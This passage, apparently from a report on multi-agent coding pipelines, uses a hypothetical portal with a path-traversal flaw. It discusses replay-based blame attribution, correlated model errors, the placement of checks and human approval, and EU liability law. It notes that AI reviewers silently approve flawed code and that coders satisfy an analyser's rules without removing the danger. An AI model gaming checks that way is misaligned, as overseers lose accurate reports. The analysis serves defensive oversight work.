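*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest repair to a failed run. A language model proposes three slightly corrected versions of each step. The system substitutes each version in turn and recomputes the later steps. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of its three versions makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. Among the successful versions, the system keeps the one that changes the least text. For the portal's coder, that might be the original function with one added line that checks the folder.

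CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in mathematics, programming, web search and medical research. On short Python problems, it repaired 41.2%. Self-Refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, repaired 80.3% of these but made larger changes. A developer who only wants working code might reasonably prefer Self-Refine, but a large rewrite makes it harder to tell which part was wrong.

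Some of the repairs were also never tested by an actual rerun. The system ran the corrected code for the Python problems, but for the web tasks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The model that wrote the repairs also had the correct answer, and without that answer performance on the web-search questions fell by 21 percentage points. The rule that one success in three is enough would be especially risky for the portal. If each run had a 40% chance of being safe, three edits that did nothing would produce at least one safe run 78% of the time.

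Several methods published in 2026 take more care to distinguish a real repair from a lucky rerun. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome of the replay to revise the original diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it inserts a repair message at the suspect step, and its controls include a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. Lin and colleagues report better accuracy on four benchmarks than other methods using the same model. Their title refers to silent failures, but they tested reasoning and tool use, not vulnerabilities.

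Luan and colleagues compared edits at suspicious steps with plain reruns on 536 failed web tasks. Rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired 6.9% of the failures. A single edit at a step with visible symptoms, such as an agent repeating itself, repaired 20.2%, while a single replay from a random step repaired 3.7%. The edited runs also received advice about the symptom, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice.

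Canale and Soulis ran the strictest test. They showed 13 current models a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office and let each model replace one action. A model's score is the success rate after its replacement minus the success rate after a placebo, with the run continued five times from each. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash's replacement lowered the number of successes from three in five to none.

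Agreement about the faulty step did not guarantee a good repair. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice in 87% of the cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair also doesn't identify the agent that introduced the flaw. If someone replaced the portal tester's last request with an attack, the tester would find the flaw and might save the run, but the unsafe line would still have come from the design.

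### When the restored run is not the same run

All these comparisons assume that the restored pipeline is in the same state as the original. An investigator can restore it from a snapshot (a saved copy of the files, messages and other data), or start from the beginning and feed the agents their recorded results until they reach the right step.

Luan and colleagues reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of reruns when they reused recorded results, compared with 68.0% when the agents started from scratch. Most of their replays reused only two or three steps. When at least nine steps could be reused, the improvement was about 26 percentage points instead of 10. Long coding runs might therefore benefit more, although these results come from web tasks.

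A less obvious problem with snapshots is that a restored run can differ from the live one, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated in November 2026. They saved 24 states from a test environment in which tool calls failed at random, then continued each state with a fixed script instead of a language model. The snapshots matched exactly when compared by hash, and the restored process started with the same random seed as the live run. But the continuation differed from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

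The cause was the random number generator. A seed determines a sequence of numbers, and the live run had already used some of them before the snapshot. The restored run started the sequence over, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

Comparing restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the error. Five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. An investigator has to compare a restored copy with the live run, or with a run rebuilt separately from the recorded steps. Checking only whether the task succeeded would not have revealed the error either, because the final grade was the same in every case.

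Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined the same problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email, phone and payments. They took 71 old failed runs and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. They then varied how they controlled the random numbers and how strictly they compared the results:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers also reset before every interaction |
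|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished within the time limit, so its final state is unknown. Most of the gap in the first row came from the expiry times of login tokens in the printed text. These had little effect here because the recorded code could not react to them, but a live agent might have reacted to them. The gap in the second row came from four runs in which the stored data differed, including password reset codes.

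Two reconstructions that passed every check could still behave differently at the next step. Liu and Lu ran the same short program on such a pair. The program logged out and then tried to use an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted the token, but the other rejected it because repeated logins had produced identical tokens, so logging out had also cancelled the earlier login.

This problem matters in security investigations because attackers often exploit login tokens and reset codes. The portal's path traversal doesn't depend on either, so the problem is less likely to affect its test.

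### Hosted models, withdrawn models and tools with side effects

A company can save its own random numbers but not those of a model on a vendor's servers. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model at a higher temperature, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. On a model they served themselves, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs from one provider are a small sample, but a company shouldn't assume that a seed will make a hosted agent repeat its answers. The company can still compare how often the flaw ships with and without a change, as in the portal's table.

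A withdrawn model is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the portal's break-in happens two years after the release, and the vendor no longer offers the reviewer's model. The company can still rerun the old code and feed in the reviewer's recorded answers up to the point of the change, but it can't find out what the old reviewer would have done with a different instruction. Even if a newer model catches the flaw, the old one might still have missed it. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a fallback in which a language model judges hypothetical repairs from the log, but the method doesn't test those judgements by running the agents.

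Replaying is also difficult when tools affect the outside world. If the portal's pipeline can merge code, email customers or release software, 240 replays could do each of these 240 times. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and demonstrates the method with imitations. The company could return recorded results instead, but these cover only the agent's original requests, and the agent may make new ones after the change. Live tools can also respond differently during a replay. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's server had received too many requests and refused one that it had answered in the original run.

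Adding replay to an existing system also takes work. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because messages alone were not enough to restore a run, so they collected new failures with saved states. They describe adding checkpoints to the two agent frameworks as a substantial engineering effort.

### The cost of testing every step

The number of continuations needed is the number of candidate steps, times the number of changes to try at each step, times the number of repeats. A run with 50 steps, two changes per step and 40 repeats would need 4,000 continuations, plus the placebos, and each continuation may call a model dozens of times. Few companies would pay for that to explain one flaw. The portal's 240 continuations are feasible only because someone has narrowed the search to a few candidate steps.

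*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a small statistical model that chooses which steps to replay. The model uses 13 features of each step, such as how many other steps depend on it, and once trained it needs no replays to make its choices. On kinds of traces it had not seen in training, its top five choices included 93% of the steps that replay would have marked as most important. A search that used about 12 replays per trace found 91%.

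However, the model was trained on replays that removed one event at a time, mostly in traces built from question-answering tasks. A missing security check has no event to remove, so the method would probably miss many flaws caused by omissions. For the portal, it would make more sense to start with the vulnerable line and test the steps that specified, wrote or checked it.

### A proposed reporting standard

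Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. The person making the claim should restore the same agent to the same state, change only the part of the history that supposedly mattered, and run it forward. They describe four kinds of change, which in the portal's case could look like this:

- **Correct an error:** show the coder a design that includes the folder check.
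- **Change the source:** give the coder the same unsafe design, word for word, but present it as the user's request instead of the planner's.
- **Substitute neutral text of the same length:** find out whether a long history alone makes the coder careless.
- **Insert an error:** add the unsafe invoice function to a codebase that never contained it.

The files have to match the edited history. If the company corrects the design in the coder's messages but leaves the unsafe version in the repository, the coder faces a contradiction that wasn't in the original run.

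The report should also include a replay certificate, which measures how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. The two runs must have the same sequence of events if the claim is about that exact sequence, or similar rates, within a margin chosen beforehand, if the claim is about how often something happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept an attribution method that uses fewer resources if someone had validated it on a representative set of cases whose causes had been tested.

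They found no measured certificate in any existing method they examined, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay. ReplayRCA already does something similar by checking that every recorded tool result reappears exactly before it makes a change. Reproducing results exactly is much easier in a simulated shop with no hidden randomness than in a company's real systems.

There are good reasons not to require all this everywhere. The experiment behind the proposal found many differences between restored and live runs but no change in any final grade, and it involved no language model. In the AppWorld study, the choice of random numbers also did not change how many verdicts matched. Many imperfect replays may still identify the right agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that nobody has measured how these differences affect a model's behaviour.

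A certificate for a hosted model could also cost more than the investigation. They estimate that showing two success rates agree to within five percentage points could take about 1,500 independent pairs of runs. If a court accepted, or a contract allowed, only certified replays, a vendor could escape blame by withdrawing its model.

The company can repair the portal without proving which agent caused the flaw. It needs only to add the folder check and keep the attack as a permanent test. A certificate is more worthwhile when a vendor's money depends on the answer, or when researchers make general claims about why agents fail. In other cases, the company could report how many reruns it did, what it compared them with and how well the unedited reruns matched, and mark any conclusion drawn only from the log as untested.

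## Where to put checks and human approval

A folder check and a permanent attack test would stop the portal's flaw from returning, but the next flaw will probably be a different one. To prevent flaws nobody has seen yet, the company has to decide where in the pipeline to look for them and which changes a person should approve. Adding checks helps less than it seems to if they all miss the same flaws.

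### How often a flaw gets through

A flaw ships if an agent introduces it and every check then misses it:

```
P(flaw ships) = P(an agent introduces it)
              × P(check 1 misses it)
              × P(check 2 misses it, given that check 1 missed it)
              × ... and so on for each further check
```

In a hypothetical pipeline, agents introduce a flaw in 10% of changes, the reviewer misses 40% of flaws and the tester misses 50%. If the tester's misses are independent of the reviewer's, 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 2% of changes ship with a flaw. If the tester instead misses 90% of the flaws that the reviewer missed, 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 3.6% of changes ship with a flaw.

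The tester may miss the same share of flaws in both cases. If the reviewer misses 40 of 100 flaws, a tester that misses 36 of those 40 and 14 of the other 60 still misses 50 in total, but the reviewer also catches most of the flaws that the tester catches. A company that measured each check separately would get miss rates of 40% and 50% either way, and couldn't tell whether 2% or 3.6% of its changes were flawed.

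A third check that catches half of the remaining flaws would reduce 3.6% to 1.8%. A second tester much like the first, which again missed 90% of the remaining flaws, would reduce it only to 3.24%.

The company can measure how much the checks overlap by planting known flaws in trial changes and running every check on each change. Normal operation doesn't produce this data, because a change that fails review goes back to the coder and the tester never sees the flaw. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the real miss rates are probably higher than the measured ones.

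### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using a different model for each role makes the checks more independent, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites that research as finding that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

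The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

Programs written by different models also fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, then simulated running several of the programs and taking the majority output. With five programs, the share of problems solved correctly rose from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from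 the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. That is a bad sign for security, because attackers also use unusual inputs. However, Nogueira and colleagues tested only whether the programs worked, and many of their models were small or old.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the program using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many agents had calculated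 the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Of all possible groups of three programs, 68% made no errors, compared with 56% of single programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, but this overstates the benefit, since more than half of the single-program failures came from one program that the other two in its group could outvote.

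These experiments tested models as authors, not as reviewers. Song tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A review by a cheap model from another developer helped no more than a second review by Claude Opus 4.6.

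A reviewer that rewrites code can also break working code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review each other's solutions without running them. Claude's reviews raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing three failing programs but breaking thirteen working ones. The escape formula assumes that someone correctly fixes every flaw a check finds, so a company should rerun all the earlier checks after a reviewer changes the code.

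The portal's two checks both missed the flaw because the agents were instructed to check only that the feature worked. Two different models with those instructions would probably have missed it as well. Before paying for a second model, the company should tell at least one of its checkers to look for ways to attack the feature.

### Four places to put a check

| Position | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
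|---|---|---|
| On the plan | A missing safeguard, before anyone builds on the plan | Flaws the coder adds or copies |
| At each handoff | A lost requirement, or a file that changed on the way | A flaw that the agents pass on faithfully |
| On the finished change | The unsafe line itself, including in files nobody asked for | Problems that depend on the live server or on other changes |
| Before release | Flaws that appear only when the whole program runs | Any attack that nobody thinks to try |

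The plan is a natural place for the first check, because most of the flaws in the Tampere team's multi-agent cases were already visible in the plan or design, and a plan is short and easy to change. But a corrected design alone would not have protected the portal, so the check must also produce a written requirement, such as "no request may return a file outside the reports folder". The pipeline can then give that requirement to the coder, reviewer and tester, which would make every later check more likely to catch the flaw.

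Checks at a handoff are mostly mechanical. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can't start until the software has confirmed its instructions and budget and checked the hash of the artifact it receives. A handoff check could also compare the sender's and receiver's lists of requirements and stop the work if a requirement is missing.

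A check on the finished change is hard to do without because it covers the code that will ship. The last check, before release, can include an attack on a running copy of the program, as in the `../marker.txt` test from the previous section. It is the only one of the four that would reliably reveal that a later change had made a harmless internal function reachable from the public internet. Flaws found at this stage also take the most work to fix, since the company may have to redo everything from the plan onwards.

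### A pipeline with a security advisor

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, tested a pipeline with security work at several of these points. It has four agents:

1. The planner writes a short plan for what the program should do.
2. The coder writes a draft from the plan.
3. The security advisor looks for possible weaknesses in the task, the plan and the draft. If it finds any, it looks up published security standards and writes guidelines for this particular program. It also checks that the guidelines don't conflict with what the program has to do.
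4. The coder writes the real version, following both the plan and the guidelines.
5. The reviewer checks separately whether the program works and whether it follows the guidelines. The coder then has up to two rounds to fix any problems.

The agents receive only structured artifacts, such as the plan or the guidelines, not each other's conversations. Yu and colleagues describe an older system with a shared conversation, where a program cleaned up a file path in a way that failed if the file did not exist. The agent responsible for functionality should have noticed, but after reading the security agent's comments it started to write about security too. When Yu and colleagues gave their agents the full shared history, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by about 20 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini on one benchmark, and by about 9 with GPT-4o on another.

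On CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks, MACGEN raised the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 19.61 points over asking the model directly. On BaxBench, which asks for a whole web backend and tests it with real attacks, the average gain was 10.57 points with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models gained more, with GPT-5.1 rising from 35.71% to 51.53% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 42.35% to 61.22%. Even with MACGEN, nearly two in five of Claude's backends were either broken or open to attack.

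The results with some of the agents removed help to show where a check is most useful. These are for GPT-4o on CWEval, in per cent:

| Agents added to the coder | Program works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.67 | 50.42 |
| Planner | 84.87 | 54.62 |
| Reviewer | 80.67 | 62.18 |
| Security advisor | 73.95 | 66.39 |
| Planner and reviewer | 84.87 | 65.55 |
| Planner and security advisor | 78.99 | 68.07 |
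| All three | 79.83 | 70.59 |

The security advisor helped most, even though it broke some working programs. Adding the reviewer to the planner and the advisor improved the result by only three tasks out of 119. All the agents ran on the same model, so the reviewer may have missed many of the same flaws as the advisor.

For GPT-4o at least, security advice worked best after a first draft and before the final version. In another of the tests, the advisor couldn't see the draft code and based its guidelines only on the task and plan. The full pipeline then produced correct and secure programs only 56.30% of the time, compared with 65.55% with no advisor at all. General advice given without seeing the code seems to have led the coder to break things.

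A reviewer may still be worth having as protection against tampering. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) found in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* that pipelines with a reviewer role resist tampering better.

### Would more attempts do just as well?

A pipeline with four agents makes many more model calls than a single request, and the extra calls might explain much of its success. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) examines this possibility. It systematically reviews 628 studies on techniques for making generated code more secure, efficient or readable. It then retests ten techniques, including a coder paired with a reviewer, on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls.

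The baseline was best-of-*n*, a simple method in which the model writes several versions of the program and a ranking formula that relies heavily on a static analyser chooses one. With 4, 8 or 16 calls, best-of-*n* matched or beat the reviewer design in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on each measure that the ranking did not directly reward, including CWEval and BaxBench. It did about as well against planning, self-criticism and looking up guidelines.

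Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Only one clearly beat best-of-*n* at the technique's own goal, which is about what chance would produce, and 22 did clearly worse. Yet 51 of the 66 had looked better than a single attempt. A company whose results improve after adding a reviewer agent should therefore check whether spending the same money on extra attempts would have improved them as much.

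Yu and colleagues compared MACGEN with a single request, so some of its gain may come from the extra calls. But extra calls can't explain all of the gain, because a rival multi-agent system used more than six times as many tokens as MACGEN on the Python tasks and did worse on CWEval with all six models.

Best-of-*n* can also only choose among the versions it has. For the portal, this means that if every version copies the old invoice function, every version is vulnerable, and the company needs a check that can reject them all.

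### Checks that don't depend on a language model

A static analyser such as CodeQL applies human-written rules to a map of the program's parts and how data moves between them. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) contrasts this with an AI reviewer, which relies on patterns learned from code and documentation. A rule can follow `requested_name` from the customer's request to the call that opens the file and report that nothing restricts it on the way. It would report this on every run, regardless of how familiar the code looks or what the AI reviewer concluded.

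The analyser therefore has different blind spots from the model. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) scanned four website plugins with known vulnerabilities. The free version of Semgrep, a popular analyser, found none of the known flaws, while a language model found three of the four. Better rules might have caught more. Two analysers may also disagree, as *LLM-CSEC* (2025) observed with CodeQL and Snyk Code, because each has its own rules. Analysers are especially weak when the safeguard depends on the business, because general rules can't cover specific requirements such as letting only a customer's own accountant see a report.

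The two kinds of check work best together. Kadam cites a comparison in which combining several models with static analysis improved secure code generation by up to 47.3% over a single model, while collaboration between models without static analysis improved it by 8.9% to 22.3%.

An analyser is less useful as an independent check if the coder has already used it to correct its work. In Kadam's tests, coders that repeatedly fixed whatever the analyser reported beat best-of-*n* only on the analyser's own count of problems. On one benchmark, their share of working programs fell by up to 9.94 points. The coder may learn to satisfy the analyser's rules without removing the danger. A company could give the coder one analyser and use another, with different rules, for the final check.

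### Does agent-written code need more scrutiny?

Evidence is mixed on whether agents write riskier code than people do, which would be a reason to have a person approve everything agents write. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala) found at least one suspicious pattern in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests from coding agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found at least one suspicious pattern in only 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's (an odds ratio of 0.63).

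Both studies used the same public collection of pull requests but looked for different things. Sakib and colleagues examined only sensitive files, such as build settings and scripts. About 82% of what they found concerned the software supply chain, mostly third-party components installed without a fixed version. Kraishan searched ordinary Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code for eight types of weakness, such as passwords written into the program. The 38.9% figure also has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

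*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) does contradict Kraishan. It found that agents' code triggered 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. All three studies counted warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Kraishan's data also end in July 2025, several generations of models ago.

Who wrote the code is therefore a poor guide to what needs approval, and the kind of file seems more useful. In Sakib and colleagues' data, the rate of suspicious patterns was highest, at 87.6%, for build files and files for Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

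### Which changes a person should approve

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers' time was already scarce before agents started writing code. Kraishan found that pull requests from GitHub Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews. Those from Claude Code were about eight times as long as most others and waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review.

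Suppose the portal's pipeline produces 200 changes a day and the company has one engineer with 400 minutes to review them. That allows two minutes per change, barely enough to read the description. If only 20 of the changes need approval, the engineer can spend 20 minutes on each.

Changes to authentication code, permission code and build settings are strong candidates for human review. Authentication code checks who a user is, and permission code controls what that user may do, so one mistake in either can expose every customer's data while all the features keep working. Build settings control how source code becomes the released program, and they often have access to passwords and signing keys. The Snowflake flaw was in a build settings file.

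The portal's download function belongs to none of these groups, so sorting changes by topic alone would miss it. The company should add a group for code that uses outside input to open a file, run a command or query a database. An analyser can find most such code automatically. The agents shouldn't decide which of their own changes are risky, because a planner that omits the folder check will probably also describe the feature as routine.

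Talluri and colleagues base human approval on the type of action an agent proposes, with four levels of risk: reading, internal actions, writing and executing. This is sensible for an agent that might delete files, but it gives a vulnerable download function the same risk level as a corrected spelling mistake, since both are changes to a file. They tested the system only on a stand-in for real programming work, and measured its speed and how it assigned tasks, but not whether the approvals prevented harm.

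*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers altogether. It concedes that an agent may silently approve code when a person would have admitted being unsure, and that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. Its main remedy is to require several agents to agree, preferably on different models. Because models often fail together, unanimous approval from five agents is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It may be enough for a change to a help page, but the company has good reason to want a check that doesn't come from another language model when the change is to the login system.

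### Approving without understanding

A person's approval adds little if the person can't judge the change. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested people on a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, people using it missed the problem more often than people working without one. An engineer who sees "review approved, all tests passed" is in a similar position. In terms of the escape formula, the engineer becomes more likely to miss the flaws that the agents missed.

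The evidence from programming points the same way, although none of it tests the approval of a pipeline's work directly. Kadam cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Sakib and colleagues found 74 working passwords and keys in the pull requests they studied, and only 14 had drawn a warning from a person or a security tool. (Humans had put in about two thirds of the 74.)

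*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that reviewers accepted agents' security-related changes 15.8 percentage points less often than agents' other changes. For changes written by people, the gap was 4.3 points. But reviewers can be suspicious of a change without finding its flaw, and their extra suspicion depends on recognising that the change affects security, which isn't clear from a description like "Add report download".

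An easy precaution is to show the approver the code before the agents' verdicts, so that the approver has to form an opinion without knowing that two other checks have already passed.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to software, which usually comes from many people and companies. A coding pipeline adds more contributors. Each of the portal's vendors can blame another, and the engineer who set up the reviewer can say that its instructions were meant to cover only functionality.

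Naming one person as the approver may only move the blame to someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

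One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. A row of green ticks beside the portal's code could mislead an approver in the same way, because it shows only that the tests passed and not whether anyone tried an attack.

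If nobody can work out how to divide responsibility among the vendors, managers and engineers, it becomes tempting to blame the one person named in the approval record. The record should therefore also name whoever decided what the approver would see and how much time they would have to review it.

Approvers should sometimes take the blame. An engineer who had the facts, the time and the power to refuse, but approved the portal without reading it, failed in a duty. If approvers were never accountable, their signatures would mean very little. Under Jarmak's rule to "assign responsibility only where control exists", approvers are responsible for careless decisions but not for the company's decision to give them only two minutes to review. Whether an approval also shifts legal liability is a separate matter.

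### What an approver needs

The first thing is usable information. Compare two screens that the company could show an engineer before releasing the report download:

```
Report download: feature matches request
Agent review: approved
Tests: 3 of 3 passed
[Approve]
```

```
This change opens files using a name supplied by the customer.
Folder restriction:   none found
File names tested:    march.pdf, april.pdf, one missing report
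Not tested:           names containing ".."
Based on:             invoice_download.py (no security review on record)
[Approve]  [Reject]  [Ask a security engineer]
```

Both screens are accurate, but only the second would let a competent engineer stop the flaw in a few minutes. An analyser and the trace can supply nearly everything on that screen. If the coder wrote the summary instead, the summary would probably leave out the folder restriction, just as the code did.

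The approver also needs enough knowledge to understand the answer. An engineer who has never heard of path traversal may see "none found" and not question it, which is why the third button matters. Approvers also need enough time to review, and a company that measures engineers by how quickly they clear the queue rewards them for skipping the review.

A refusal also has to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead. In an effective gate, the release system blocks the code unless that exact revision has been approved. Otherwise, the coder could fix a small problem after the approval and accidentally release code that nobody has reviewed.

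The company can test all of this by occasionally submitting a change with a known flaw in a copy of the system that can't reach customers. If the engineer rejects the change but the release proceeds, the gate doesn't work. If the engineer approves it, the company should examine the screen, the workload and the training before blaming anyone. Over many trials, the company can estimate the last number in the escape formula, which is the share of flaws that the engineer approves after every agent has missed them.

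## Which company or person is liable

Customers harmed through the portal would normally claim against the company that ran it and would rarely need to know which agent made the mistake. Identifying the agent matters more if the company later tries to recover the money from its suppliers.

Four parties could face claims over the flaw. A model developer trained the language model behind the agents. A tool maker built that model into a coding agent and sold access to it, and the planner and reviewer may have come from other tool makers. The company ran the pipeline and supplied the portal. The fourth party would be one of the company's engineers, if that engineer approved the release.

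### The leaked files and data protection law

In the break-in as first described, the attacker read files and nobody was injured, so the customers' best claim in the European Union would be under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, when a company breaks the rules.

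The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). It held that a successful attack doesn't prove that the security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was adequate. It also held that fear that the data will be misused can count as damage. The portal's owner would have to justify releasing, without a security check, code that let strangers open files. A reviewer agent's approval of the code would hardly help the owner, since nobody had asked that agent about security.

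The suppliers would mostly not be liable under such a claim, because GDPR liability falls on the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and on firms that handle the data on its behalf. A tool maker whose agent wrote the code but never handled the customers' data belongs to neither group.

### Software becomes a product

A different set of rules covers physical harm and damaged property. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that didn't mention software. It imposes liability without fault, so the injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

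Software now counts as a product however the customer gets it, including over the internet, so a portal that runs only on the company's servers is covered. The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so the company can't avoid liability by arguing that it never sold the portal. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

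Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work, even partly |
| Leaked data or loss of privacy | No |
| Purely financial loss | No |

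The portal's customers would get nothing under this directive for the leak itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the same gap also applies to firms that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable for injuries but not for money an agent loses. If an attacker had deleted a customer's family photos, that would count as damage, but the customer might receive little compensation if they had a free backup.

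Suppose the portal also lets customers control their home heating. An attacker uses the unsafe download function to read the server's control keys, then switches off the heating in several houses in January. One customer falls ill from the cold and a burst pipe ruins another's floor, so both have a claim under the directive.

Even so, the new rules might not cover them because of the date. The portal's run was recorded in September 2026, so the 1985 rules would apply, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. If the company had instead launched the portal in 2024 and added the download function in January 2027, the new rules would apply only if the addition was a "substantial modification". In general, that means a change to the product's original performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and that also creates or increases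 a hazard. The unsafe function plainly created a hazard, but it is much less clear that a download button changes the portal's purpose. The rest of this example assumes that the whole portal is new in 2027.

### Are the suppliers liable to the customer too?

The company is the portal's manufacturer, and its liability extends to defective components. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. If the portal used a language model to answer customers' questions, that model would clearly be a component.

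A coding agent is harder to classify because a component has to be integrated into the product or connected to it, and the agent only helped to make the portal. An injured customer could instead argue that the agent is itself a defective product, since the European Union treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The model would then be a component of the agent, so the model's developer could be liable too.

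The tool maker could reply that the public may not expect a coding agent to write safe code every time, particularly when its instructions tell users to check the output. It could add that the damage happened only because the company released the code. It could also point out that the directive classes "the mere source code of software" as information, to which product liability doesn't apply. That exclusion wouldn't protect the company, whose code was running on a live server, but it might help a supplier that delivered only text. No court could have settled this yet, because the rules don't apply until 9 December.

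If a court treated the coder's output as a component, the coder's supplier would have another defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The portal's coder received a design that already contained the unsafe join. The trace would help the supplier prove this defence, even though another agent produced the design, because the company adopted that design as its own.

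Many model developers are based outside the EU. When they make a product available in the EU, an injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

### What the customer has to prove

The customer whose floor is ruined has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive specifically mentions cybersecurity weaknesses, and a heating service that discloses its keys to strangers would clearly be defective. The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the company's liability to the customer, but the customer's own carelessness could, for instance if they had ignored an update that would have prevented the damage.

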